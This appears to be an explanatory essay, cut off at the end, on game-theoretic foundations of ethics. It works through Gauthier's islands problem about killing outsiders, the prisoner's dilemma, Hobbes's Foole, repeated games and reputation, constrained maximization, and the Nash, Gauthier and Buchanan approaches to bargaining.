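# Game theory as a foundation for ethics: cooperation, scarcity and the killing of outsiders

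## What does it mean to base ethics on game theory?

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Since the 1950s, some philosophers and economists have used it to ask where moral rules come from and why anyone should keep them. Their best-known proposal treats moral rules as terms of cooperation. People who care mostly about their own ends still do better if everyone refrains from theft, fraud and killing, so each has a reason to accept rules against these things, provided the others accept them too. The argument is appealing mainly because it doesn't rely on divine command or assume that people are kind.

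If the rule against killing is a term of cooperation, it is also hard to see what protects a stranger whom nobody cooperates with or has reason to fear. The philosopher David Gauthier (1979) illustrated this problem in *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* with a story about two islands. The Purple People have kept their numbers down, conserved their resources and built a just society, while the Green People, across a stormy ocean, have squandered theirs and are close to collapse. Neither people knows of the other until a Purple expedition discovers the Greens, who cannot cross the ocean or send messages over it. The two islands together cannot support everyone at the Purple standard of living, and the Purples could wipe out the Greens with no risk of serious retaliation.

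Some Purples want to rescue the Greens at great sacrifice to themselves, some want to look for mutually useful exchanges, and some want to leave them alone. A fourth party, the Hobbists, argues that the Purples have nothing to gain from any agreement and should kill the Greens and take what they have. Gauthier was defending a theory of justice built on mutual advantage, the condition that everyone bound by a set of rules does better with the rules than without them. On that basis alone he could find no fault in the Hobbists' reasoning: the Purples had "every reason to eliminate them and acquire their resources". He still thought the killing would be wrong, even if no Purple cared at all about any Green. He suggested that the Greens have rights and that the Purples are under constraints "stronger than any which are generated by mutual advantage". To answer the Hobbists, he needed a further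 principle limiting what the strong may do before any bargaining begins, and in 1979 he did not claim to have derived it from self-interest.

### Games, payoffs and equilibria

In game theory, a game is any situation in which people or animals interact. Each player has possible plans, called strategies, and each combination of strategies leads to an outcome. A payoff is a number that represents how a player ranks an outcome. The economist Ken Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, stresses that payoffs need not be money and players need not be selfish, since the numbers only describe what a player would choose, whatever the motive. Even a parent who cares only about a child's health has payoffs. Self-interest is an extra assumption, which philosophers who want to derive morality usually add because the derivation would prove much less if it started with people who already cared about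 others.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice. Driving on the left in Britain and driving on the right in France are both equilibria, because a lone driver in either country would gain nothing by switching sides. Neither convention is morally better than the other. An equilibrium is stable, but it may be fair, unfair or wasteful.

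In the prisoner's dilemma, the famous wasteful case, each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave a military version in 1977, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) sets out with numbers. Two soldiers hold a mountain pass with mortars. If both stay, they will stop the enemy, but both will almost surely be injured. If both flee, the enemy will take the pass and capture them. If only one stays, that soldier will die and the other will escape unharmed. Each cell in the table gives the first soldier's payoff, then the second's.

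| | Second soldier stays | Second soldier flees |
|---|---|---|
| **First soldier stays** | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
| **First soldier flees** | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

If the second soldier stays, the first gets 3 by fleeing and 2 by staying. If the second flees, the first gets 1 by fleeing and 0 by staying. So the first soldier does better to flee either way, and the second, who is in the same position, reasons the same way. Both flee, and each gets 1. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, although both soldiers would prefer that both stay and get 2 each. If they could make a binding agreement, the payoffs (1, 1) would be their disagreement point, meaning what each party gets if they reach no agreement. The cooperative surplus would be what they gain together beyond those payoffs by both staying, which is one extra unit each.

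A promise to stay does not help much, because each soldier has the same reason to break it as to flee in the first place. They need something like a chain that ties them to their mortars. Ullmann-Margalit suggested that moral norms bind people as the chain would, through their commitment to keep their promises and to punish those who don't. Gauthier describes the same dilemma with more players. Several factories each save money by discharging waste into the air, whatever the others do, but the combined smoke may cost them more than clean disposal would have.

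Binmore thinks that a generation of scholars made far too much of this game. In his view, it is stacked as strongly as possible against cooperation, and humans would never have become social animals if human life had really been like that. He therefore sees no paradox in rational players defecting. He is right about a single round, since the payoffs already include everything the players care about. But most human dealings are not single rounds, and it is a large, separate question whether repetition, reputation or some revised idea of rationality can make cooperation reasonable. The matrix still illustrates well what a moral rule has to do.

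It also helps explain the problem with the Greens. Each soldier wants the other's help in holding the pass. Gauthier confines questions of distributive justice to situations like this, where everyone ends up worse off than they could be when each makes the best reply to the others. The Hobbists think the Purples and Greens are not in such a situation. In their view, the Purples do best by attacking, and any outcome that is better for the Greens is worse for the Purples, so no rule could make both groups better off.

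### From Hobbes to Vanderschraaf

The idea is much older than the mathematics. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argued that people with no common power over them live in a war of all against all. Nobody is strong enough to be safe, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or in alliance with others. Everyone therefore has reason to seek peace on terms that others will also accept. David Hume, in 1740, described how people settle into conventions by gradual trial and error and keep promises to preserve the trust they will need later. He also wrote at length about justice when goods run short. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded modern game theory in 1944. The first professional philosopher to apply it formally to a moral problem was Richard Braithwaite, in a lecture he gave at Cambridge in December 1954 and published as *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral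 Philosopher* (1955). He considered two neighbours, a jazz trumpeter and a classical pianist, who disturb each other's playing. Braithwaite used Nash's work on bargaining to divide the playing time between them, and gave more of it to the neighbour who would suffer less if both played at once.

Game theory hasn't changed moral philosophy as statistics changed the social sciences, which was Braithwaite's hope, but it has produced a distinct line of work. Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) and Binmore's two-volume *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998) were arguably the first complete moral theories on this foundation. In 1996 Brian Skyrms used evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread through a population when the more successful ones multiply. In one of his models, pairs of agents claim a third, a half or two thirds of some good, and get nothing if their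 claims add up to more than the whole. Most starting populations end with everyone claiming half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeated the exercise from 200 random starting points and found the same pattern. When agents were slightly more likely to meet others with the same strategy, every run ended in equal shares. In 2019 Peter Vanderschraaf analysed conventions as equilibria and used Nash's bargaining theory in an account of the social contract.

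### Explaining moral rules and justifying them

These writers do not all have the same aim. Skyrms's model offers an explanation of why people so often split things equally, but it does not show that they ought to. Binmore says explicitly that his own theory is also descriptive. He begins with vampire bats, which die if they go without blood for more than about sixty hours. A bat that has fed will sometimes regurgitate blood for a hungry roostmate, even an unrelated one, and is much more likely to do so for a bat that has helped it before. Binmore thinks human fairness grew out of the same need for insurance against hunger. When he asks himself what authority he has for preferring one kind of society to another, he answers that he has "no source of moral authority at all", and that nobody else has one either.

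Gauthier went further. He set out to derive part of morality from a theory of rational choice that contains no morality, so that a person who asked why they should be just would get an answer in terms of their own preferences. Suppose someone takes the largest slice of cake and another person complains that this is unfair. Gauthier refuses to reply that the greedy person, deep down, prefers to consider the others, or that true rationality gives everyone's preferences equal weight, because either reply would assume the morality he is trying to derive.

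A correct explanation of why a norm exists may not justify following it. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, moral philosophers mainly want to know what they should do, and a person who learns the function of a norm can still ask whether to follow it. Researchers have offered evolutionary explanations of men's propensity to rape and of the human habit of ranking people by race, but these explanations do not justify either. The persistence of a norm also does little to justify it, since a group whose members are willing to punish deviants can sustain almost any norm. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the online notebook *Ethics, Game Theory and Biology* (2001), recalls the ancient observation that even a band of robbers must keep certain rules among themselves or perish. This reasonably explains why robbers are honest with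 one another, but it gives the travellers they rob no protection.

Defenders of the evolutionary approach have a partial reply. If everyone around me follows a norm, I usually do best to follow it too, so the fact that explains my conduct also gives me a reason for it. This is true of driving on the left in Britain, but it is equally true of joining a blood feud wherever refusing would leave a person worse off than joining.

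### Contractarianism and contractualism

Philosophers who want a justification often appeal to a contract, usually a hypothetical one, and hold that the right rules are those people would agree to. They disagree about who these people are and what motivates them. Contractarianism is the view that moral rules are those self-interested agents would agree to for their own advantage. It descends from Hobbes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* lists Gauthier, Jan Narveson and the economist James Buchanan as its leading modern exponents. Contractualism, whose central figures are John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, is the view that moral rules are those agreed to under conditions that already require impartiality or respect for others. Rawls imagines people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. Scanlon lets them know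 who they are, and counts an act as wrong if it breaks principles that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement".

Contractarians and contractualists both expect people to justify themselves to one another, but for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that for contractarians, justifying my conduct to you is a useful way to get you to do what serves my interests, while for contractualists, wanting to justify it to you is part of being a moral agent. Game theory is more useful to contractarians because bargaining requires several parties who want different things, whereas behind Rawls's veil a single person could in principle choose for everyone.

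The difference between contractarianism and contractualism matters for the Greens. A party to a contractarian agreement must be able to contribute something to the others, or at least to threaten the arrangement, and the Greens can do neither. Critics object that this requirement may also leave out severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. On Scanlon's contractualist view, the Greens are included from the start because they are people who can weigh reasons, and they could hardly have a better reason for rejecting a principle than that it permits their extermination. But this protection depends on assuming equal moral status, which a Hobbist among the Purples denies. A contractarian can argue from premises the Hobbist accepts, but wins the argument only if the Greens have something to offer or some way to hit back.

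### Three senses of "justified"

When someone calls a killing justified, they may mean that it served the killer's interests, that the killer's group allows it, or that it was morally permissible. Arguments about game theory and outsiders can easily go wrong by confusing these meanings. Outsiders here are members of another group with which one's own group has no agreement or shared rules.

Hobbes is talking about interests when he says that, in the state of war, no way of securing oneself is "so reasonable as anticipation", by which he means mastering others, by force or trickery, before they become a danger. He adds that everyone in that state has a right to everything, "even to one another's body". This right is only a liberty and places no duty on the victim, who may fight back with equal right. Later in Part I of *Leviathan*, Hobbes holds that no action can be unjust where people have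 made no covenant, and that whatever is not unjust is just. This turns a claim about prudence into something close to a moral verdict, and it applies to every stranger with whom one has no covenant. A reader can grant that striking first is sometimes prudent and still want an argument that it is just.

In some societies people kill members of another group to avenge an insult, and their own group honours them for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the usual game-theoretic explanation, which is that such killings show the group is committed to revenge and so deter further slights. This deterrence matters most where no strong institutions keep public order. The avenger may gain nothing, since he risks his life for a deterrent that protects all his relatives. The group may not gain either, because revenge can set off a cycle of killing. Members of a group can also keep up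 a practice they would privately prefer to drop because each wrongly believes that the others are committed to it, as can happen with footbinding. So a group's approval is poor evidence that a killing served anyone's interests, and it does not settle whether the victim had a right to live.

Moral permissibility is about that last question, whether the killing wronged the person who died. Contractarians hope to show that the answer ultimately depends on interests, because the valid moral rules are the ones that self-interested people would accept. They may be right, but they need to argue for this, and using one word for both serving someone's interests and being morally permissible is not an argument. Suppose the Purples vote for the attack and it makes them richer. The killing then serves their interests and has their group's permission, but Gauthier's claim that it would be wrong is just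 as plausible as it was before the vote.

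## Why would a self-interested agent keep a moral rule?

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, a character Hobbes calls the Foole argues that it can be reasonable to break a covenant once the other party has kept their side. By then the Foole has what he wanted from the deal, so keeping his own side would be a pure loss. He does not deny that covenants are useful. But he holds that each person is responsible for his own preservation and contentment, so he sees no reason not to keep covenants when doing so benefits him and break them when it doesn't.

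The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people, Claudia and Laura, who have promised each other an exchange. As with the two soldiers at the mountain pass, each gets 2 if both deliver and 1 if neither does. If only one delivers, she gets 0 and the other gets 3. Once Claudia has delivered, Laura chooses between 2 and 3, and the Foole would tell her to take the 3. But this reasoning works only when other people don't expect it. If Claudia suspects that Laura thinks like the Foole, she will expect 0 from delivering first, so she will hold back, and both will end up with 1.

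One old answer is that the Foole overlooks what wrongdoing does to the wrongdoer. Plato thought that injustice corrupts the soul, and Henry Sidgwick pointed to the pain of a bad conscience. If guilt over breaking her promise would reduce Laura's payoff by more than one unit, the 3 is worth less to her than 2, and she will deliver. Claudia can then safely deliver first if she knows that Laura would feel guilty, even if she herself would not. A good deal of everyday trust probably works this way. But someone who feels no guilt has no such reason to keep a promise, and the project of deriving morality from self-interest was supposed to give that person a reason too.

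### Repeated dealings

Hobbes answered that a person known to break covenants cannot expect others to enter into new ones with him, and that nobody lasts long without allies. The theory of repeated games makes this argument precise. Suppose Claudia and Laura play the same game repeatedly, with no known last round. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. It is below 1 because people are impatient and because there may not be a next round. Suppose also that each delivers until the other fails to, and then never delivers again.

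If Laura always keeps her word, she can expect

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

If she cheats now, she gets 3 today and 1 in every later round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping her word is at least as good as cheating when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. Cheating gains her one unit today but loses her one unit in every later round, which outweighs the gain if she cares enough about the future. With δ at 0.9, honesty is worth 20 and cheating 12. With δ at 0.4, honesty is worth about 3.3 and cheating about 3.7, so the Foole is right that she does better by cheating. The threat is also credible, since not delivering is the best reply to someone who won't deliver.

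The lack of a known last round matters. If both players know that round 100 is the last, neither can lose any future cooperation by cheating in it, so both will cheat. Cooperating in round 99 can't prevent that, so both will cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Permanent withdrawal is a harsh penalty, and milder ones can also work. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The first tournament had fourteen entries, plus a program that moved at random, and each match lasted 200 rounds. The winner was Anatol Rapoport's Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other program's previous move. None of the top eight programs was ever the first to defect. Tit for Tat also won a second tournament, which drew 62 programs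 from entrants who knew the results of the first.

Axelrod concluded that a good strategy starts by cooperating, retaliates when exploited, and is easy for other players to understand. His results do not show that Tit for Tat is best everywhere. He found that a more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament, but it came twenty-fourth when someone entered it in the second.

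### Reputation and the folk theorem

In a large community, people rarely deal with the same partner forever. In 1986 the economist Robert Sugden proposed a strategy of cooperating with innocent partners and defecting against guilty ones. A person becomes guilty by defecting against an innocent partner but not by defecting against a guilty one, so people can punish without becoming targets themselves. If Laura cheats Claudia, Laura's later partners will refuse to cooperate with her, although she never harmed any of them. As long as she can then expect a payoff of only 1 from each of them, the calculation is the same as before, and honesty is in her interest when δ is at least 1/2. But people must be able to tell the guilty from the innocent, which gets harder as a community grows. The Foole can also reply that some of his opportunities to cheat are secret.

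A more serious difficulty is that if the players in an indefinitely repeated game are patient enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, provided it gives each player more on average than they could guarantee themselves alone. Game theorists call the group of results showing this the folk theorem. In Claudia and Laura's game, each can guarantee herself 1 per round by never delivering. Suppose that both deliver in two rounds out of three, only Claudia delivers in the third, and any departure from this pattern ends their cooperation for good. Laura averages 7/3 per round and Claudia 4/3. With δ at 0.9, Claudia still does best to keep to the pattern. She is most tempted to break it in the round just before Laura is due to exploit her, and even then keeping to it is worth about 13.4 to her and breaking it only 12.

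So exploitation can be just as stable as fairness. The same kind of threat can also hold people to rules that benefit nobody in particular, such as shunning a despised family or joining raids, as long as enough members punish those who refuse. In the repeated game, Laura has a reason to keep whichever rule her neighbours enforce.

Reputation narrows the range of stable codes, but it doesn't guarantee that those codes are decent. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) presents a model in which everyone has either a good or a bad name. A strategy specifies whether to cooperate, given one's own name and one's partner's, so there are 16 possible strategies. A norm specifies whether observers should call a person good after an encounter, given both parties' names and actions, so there are 65,536 possible norms. Peña and colleagues tested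 all 1,048,576 combinations of strategy and norm in three kinds of game: prisoner's dilemmas; snowdrift games, in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate; and stag hunts, in which each player does best to match the other.

With small rates of error, 1,024 combinations clearly stood out as both highly cooperative and hard for other strategies to invade. In all of them, people with a good reputation cooperate with others who have a good reputation and defect against those with a bad one, and observers judge people good if and only if they follow the strategy. The best-known earlier search of this kind found eight successful combinations, only two of which are among these 1,024. As the error rates approach zero, 256 combinations remain stable in every game Peña and colleagues considered. These are the ones in which people with a bad reputation make amends by cooperating, even with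 others who have a bad reputation.

This supports Hobbes's reply, since a person who cheats a partner in good standing loses their good name and suffers for it. But other codes in the group of 1,024 are harsher. In one type, people with a bad name defect against everybody, and observers restore their good name for doing so. Peña and colleagues liken this to honour cultures, where a man recovers his standing by retaliating rather than apologising. These codes are stable in all the snowdrift games and stag hunts, but not in every prisoner's dilemma.

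Three assumptions also limit the result as a reply to the Foole. Everyone in the model agrees about everyone else's reputation, as if gossip were perfect. The researchers hold each norm fixed while they test rival strategies against it, so they do not explain how a society comes to have one norm rather than another. The model also contains only one population, so it includes nobody whom a person can treat however they like without affecting their own reputation.

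### Constrained maximization

None of this helps with a deal that the Foole knows is his last, or that nobody will hear about. Gauthier wanted an answer that also covered those cases. In 1967 he wrote that a person who needs a non-moral reason to be moral cannot have one. By the time of his Tanner Lectures, *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier, 1983), he had decided that this was a mistake.

David Gauthier's argument compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for themselves, given what they expect others to do. A constrained maximizer cooperates with others who are disposed to cooperate, even when defecting would benefit them more, and defects against everyone else. If people can see each other's dispositions, two constrained maximizers will cooperate, and each gets a payoff of 2. In any other pairing both defect, and each gets 1. A constrained maximizer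 therefore never does worse than a straightforward one and sometimes does better.

The advantage comes from a partner's response to what the agent is like now, not from her reputation. She would have it even if she knew that she would face only one such dilemma in her life. An egoist who understands this has a self-interested reason to change, and Gauthier calls the change "the egoist's last act as an egoist".

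Binmore's complaint about the prisoner's dilemma applies here. If the payoffs already include everything Laura cares about, it seems contradictory to say that she could rationally choose the smaller one. Sugden explains a way around this in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*. Payoffs can record what a person would choose when no other rational agent is involved, which leaves open what she should choose when one is. In Sugden's example, a footballer must pass left or right at the same moment as a teammate runs left or right. They have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if both go left, an 11 per cent chance if both go right, and no chance otherwise. A player who asks "What should I do, given what he will do?" has no decisive reason to go right, because left is better if the teammate goes left. If the players ask "What should we do?" instead, the answer is clearly that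 both should go right, because that gives them the best chance of scoring.

Sugden reads constrained maximization as a form of this second kind of reasoning. The comparison is limited, however, because the footballers want the same thing. Once both go right, neither gains by switching, whereas Laura still gains by cheating. The example shows that Gauthier's position is coherent, but he still has to show that an agent benefits from constraint.

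### When dispositions are only partly visible

Real people cannot read each other perfectly, and a straightforward maximizer has every reason to pose as a cooperator. In *Morals by Agreement* Gauthier therefore assumes that people are "translucent", so that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out the resulting calculation. It puts the four outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1:

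- 1 is the payoff from defecting against someone who cooperates.
- u″ is the payoff when both cooperate.
- u′ is the payoff when neither cooperates, and is less than u″.
- 0 is the payoff from cooperating with someone who defects.

It also needs three probabilities:

- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one will fail to recognise him, while he recognises her and exploits her.
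- r is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

Everyone can expect at least u′ unless something better or worse happens. A constrained maximizer meets another with probability r, and with probability p they cooperate, which adds u″ − u′. She meets a straightforward maximizer with probability 1 − r, and with probability q he exploits her, which costs her u′. Her expected payoff is

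u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximizer gains only by exploiting someone. He meets a constrained maximizer with probability r and exploits her with probability q, which adds 1 − u′. His expected payoff is

u′ + rq(1 − u′).

Constraint pays when the first expression is larger than the second. Cancelling u′ and moving the loss from exploitation to the other side gives

rp(u″ − u′) > rq(1 − u′) + (1 − r)qu′.

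Dividing both sides by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

Claudia and Laura's payoffs of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 on this scale, so u′ = 1/3 and u″ = 2/3. If half the population are constrained maximizers, r = 1/2. The first term is then (2/3)/(1/3) = 2, and the second is (1/6)/(1/6) = 1. So p/q must exceed 3, which means constrained maximizers must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to fall for a cheat. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, the ratio is exactly 3, and both kinds of people can expect 0.4.

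With these payoffs the condition simplifies to p/q > 1 + 1/r, so a great deal depends on how common constrained maximizers already are.

| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 9/10 | 2.1 |
| 1/2 | 3 |
| 1/4 | 5 |
| 1/10 | 11 |

Gauthier accepts that whether people can meet such a standard is an empirical question. He grants that pretending to be a cooperator may sometimes be the best policy, but denies that it always must be, because other people may be too good at detecting the pretence or the strain of keeping it up may be too great. He also expects cooperators to get better at recognising one another, since they have so much to gain from it. That is plausible, but cheats have just as much reason to get better at hiding.

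The calculation also takes r as given. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument may work only for a single rational person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on what they all choose. In a population with no constrained maximizers, the first person to become one would have nobody to cooperate with and could only lose.

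A similar problem affects the terms on which people cooperate. Gauthier's constrained maximizers refuse terms that are clearly unfair by the standard of his bargaining theory, which discourages greedy people from demanding too much. But everyone benefits from that deterrence, including those who accept greedy offers. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, models this problem with the same payoffs as the original dilemma. Two people who both hold out for fair terms get 2 each, and two who both give in get 1 each. If only one gives in, she gets 3 and the other gets 0. Koons proposes that just people should also refuse to deal with anyone who accepts unfair terms, with anyone who deals with such people, and so on. This makes justice stable once enough people practise it, but in his model some unjust arrangements are stable too.

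### From a rational disposition to a rational act

The Foole was asking about an act, so Gauthier has to show more than which disposition is advantageous to have. Claudia has delivered, and Laura could still take 3 instead of 2. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* divides Gauthier's argument into two steps: it is rational to acquire the cooperative disposition, and once a person has it, it is rational to act on it. To connect them, Gauthier relies on the principle that an action is rational if it expresses a disposition that it was rational to adopt (MacIntosh 1992, *Buridan and the Circumstances of Justice*).

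The philosopher Derek Parfit attacked this principle in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, two people share an island, and one forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow them both up. Her only escape is to become someone who visibly ignores all threats, because threatening her would then be pointless. It would be rational for her to change. But suppose he foolishly makes another threat, and she knows he will carry it out. If she ignores it, both of them will die. Parfit thinks ignoring it would plainly be irrational, even though it was rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats.

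The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a less deadly example. An eccentric offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will dispose you, for four hours, to tear out a handful of your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" You press it, take the money and go home, where your roommate solves a jigsaw puzzle and shouts the word. It was rational to press the button, but Carlsmith doubts that it is now rational to tear out your hair.

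Gauthier's basic reply is that an agent who judges each act separately by its payoff remains a straightforward maximizer, and he has shown that this policy leaves the agent worse off. Parfit can accept that the policy has this effect, but he thinks it shows only that making oneself act irrationally is sometimes in one's interest.

Gauthier later revised his view. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that carrying out a plan is rational only if it leaves a person better off than if they had never adopted it. This resolves the bomb case, because dying is worse than the servitude the woman was trying to escape. It still supports keeping promises, since Laura gets 2 by delivering and would have had only 1 without the exchange. But it doesn't resolve the button case. A person with ten million dollars and a sore scalp is much better off than one who never pressed the button, so under the revised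 test they should tear out their hair.

Carlsmith notices a difference that may help Gauthier. The eccentric paid for the press of a button, and his payment did not depend on any prediction about what you would do afterwards, whereas Claudia delivered because she foresaw that Laura would deliver too. Gauthier could therefore also require that the benefit depended on someone foreseeing the act. The Foole's case would pass both tests, while the bomb and the button would each fail one. An orthodox game theorist will still object that Laura already has Claudia's goods, and that nothing Laura does now can change why Claudia sent them. This is the main point of disagreement, and more examples seem unlikely to settle it.

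Carlsmith is willing to cooperate in cases like Laura's, whether or not anyone calls it rational. He is more troubled that Gauthier's morality consists of terms people would have agreed to in a bargaining session that never took place, rather than promises they have actually made. Someone who has never met the eccentric has no reason to tear out their hair, even though they would have been wise to accept his offer. Gauthier replied to a similar objection in 2013 that, since the session cannot happen, keeping to its terms brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. This may persuade people who already value voluntary association, but Carlsmith doubts that it gives an egoist any reason to comply.

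## What would the parties agree to, and does strength count?

Even if a self-interested agent has reason to keep to the terms that everyone would have accepted in a bargaining session, someone still has to work out what those terms would be, and the concept of equilibrium doesn't settle it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Claudia and Laura each claim a share of a bottle of wine, and they fight if their claims add up to more than the bottle. Both would rather go without wine than fight. If Laura expects Claudia to insist on the whole bottle, Laura does best to claim nothing, so Claudia getting all the wine is an equilibrium. An even split is also an equilibrium, as is every other pair of claims that adds up to exactly one bottle.

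Game theorists call this a bargaining problem. It consists of the payoffs the parties could reach by agreeing, together with their disagreement point. A bargaining solution is a rule for picking one of the possible agreements.

### Nash's rule and Gauthier's rule

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that makes the product of the parties' gains as large as possible. If the parties would get d₁ and d₂ without an agreement, and x and y with one, the rule is to maximise

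(x − d₁)(y − d₂).

Suppose a stronger group and a weaker group can produce 10 units of food if they agree, and each extra unit is worth the same to a group however much it already has. If neither would get anything without an agreement, an even split gives the largest product of the two groups' gains, 5 × 5 = 25. A split of 6 and 4 gives 24, and a split of 9 and 1 gives only 9. Now suppose the stronger group could get 4 units without an agreement, while the weaker group would still get nothing. The stronger group would gain only 1 unit from an even split, so the product would be 1 × 5 = 5. The best split is now 7 and 3, which gives each group a gain of 3 and a product of 9.

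Nash's rule, which picks the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains, is the only one that meets four conditions listed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. No other possible agreement would give one party more without giving another less. Identical parties in identical positions are treated alike. If some of the parties apply the rule again among themselves, their shares stay the same. The result also doesn't depend on the scale used to measure each party's payoffs. Doubling all the numbers for one party doubles every product, so the same agreement still has the largest. If the rule added the gains instead, a change of scale could alter the result.

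Gauthier proposed a different rule, minimax relative concession, which, as Chiotis (2012) explains in *Morals by Convention*, draws partly on the bargaining theory of the economist Frederik Zeuthen. Each party first claims the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. The two claims add up to more than there is, so both parties have to give something up. A party's relative concession is the fraction of its possible gain that it gives up:

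relative concession = (claim − payoff) / (claim − disagreement payoff).

The rule picks the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. Gauthier reasons that equally rational people won't expect others to make a concession they would refuse to make themselves. If the stronger group can get 4 units without an agreement, it claims all 10. The weaker group claims 6, since the stronger would never accept less than 4. At 7 and 3, the stronger group's relative concession is (10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = 1/2, and the weaker group's is (6 − 3)/(6 − 0) = 1/2. Any other division of the 10 units would require a larger concession from one of the groups.

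So the two rules agree here, but they don't always. Suppose neither group gets anything without an agreement, and the weaker group can use at most 5 units because it has nowhere to store more. Nash's rule still gives each group 5. Under Gauthier's rule, the stronger group claims 10 and the weaker only 5. Each gets two thirds of its claim, about 6.7 units for the stronger group and 3.3 for the weaker. But under Nash's rule a party can lose when the available agreements improve in its favour, and Gauthier's rule has the advantage of preventing this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no rule has every property one might want, so choosing between them requires a judgement about fairness.

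In the simple ten-unit case, both rules give each group its disagreement payoff plus half the cooperative surplus, so any differences between the rows below come from the disagreement payoffs.

| Without an agreement | Disagreement payoffs (stronger, weaker) | Surplus | Agreed split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group gets anything | (0, 0) | 10 | 5 and 5 |
| The stronger group gets 4 | (4, 0) | 6 | 7 and 3 |
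| The stronger group kills the weaker and keeps 9 | (9, 0) | 1 | 9.5 and 0.5 |

In the last row, an agreement saves only the 1 unit that fighting would destroy, so the groups have only that unit to divide. The weaker group does the same work as in the first row and gets a tenth as much for it.

Braithwaite's two musicians had a milder version of this problem, since the one who suffered less from the noise could threaten to make it to get better terms. Rawls rejected this kind of leverage as a basis for ethics, writing that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a principle of justice". But every bargain needs a disagreement point, and philosophers have defended very different ones.

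### Bargaining from actual power

In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), James Buchanan starts from what people would get without law. He imagines two people on an island who each divide their effort between producing food, guarding it and stealing from the other. Eventually neither can gain by changing only their own division of effort, and Buchanan treats the result as the disagreement point. Guarding and stealing produce nothing, so both people can gain by agreeing to do less of them. In his example, they get 9 and 2 without an agreement, and 19 and 7 if both keep to one. He avoids assuming that people are naturally equal, because critics could refute a theory that relied on this with evidence that they aren't.

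A person can have this kind of power without being productive. A poor farmer may be a good thief and live better by stealing than on his own crops. Buchanan shows that such a person won't agree to respect his neighbour's property unless the neighbour first hands over enough land or goods to leave him better off than he would be by stealing. So a poor group that is good at raiding can expect some land or goods in return for stopping.

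A group that can do little damage has much worse prospects. Buchanan accepts that if people differ enough in strength, some may be able to eliminate others, but adds that the strong might prefer to let the weak work and seize most of what they produce. The agreement would then be something like a "slave contract", in which the weak produce goods for the strong and keep a little more than they need to survive. In the ten-unit example, the weaker group gets half a unit and its members stay alive. Hobbes also counted promises made under threat of death as covenants. Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, quotes Hobbes's description of people who, "subdued by the sword", promise obedience in return for their lives.

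The stronger group has a reason to accept these terms even if it doesn't care about fairness or the other group, because it gets 9.5 units instead of 9. This is the main attraction of starting from actual power, but the resulting agreement does little more than reflect which group could have killed the other.

Buchanan did not claim that such agreements were just. He wrote that slavery plainly violates basic norms of fairness, and Meadowcroft stresses that he was explaining how oppressive institutions could arise, not defending them. But Buchanan thought that later reforms should have the consent of everyone whose rights they would change. Meadowcroft argues that, by this logic, slave owners could veto abolition.

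Gauthier objected that slaves would walk away if their masters removed the chains and dismissed the guards. Buchanan replied in 1988 that a slave contract can be called coercive only by comparison with some feasible alternative, and that a slave who could not have lived independently had none. He maintained this even if the slave could not live independently because the master had captured him by force. Buchanan's test therefore makes it harder to accuse a master of coercion the more thoroughly he destroys the slave's alternatives, which is a good reason to reject it.

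### The Lockean proviso

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier rejects Buchanan's starting point. He also rejects one he attributes to the economist John Harsanyi, in which the disagreement point is what the parties would get if they carried out their threats against each other. He replaces both with the Lockean proviso, the further limit on the strong that he needed to answer the Hobbists. The name comes from John Locke's condition that people who take land from nature must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Gauthier adapted the proviso from Robert Nozick's interpretation of Locke.

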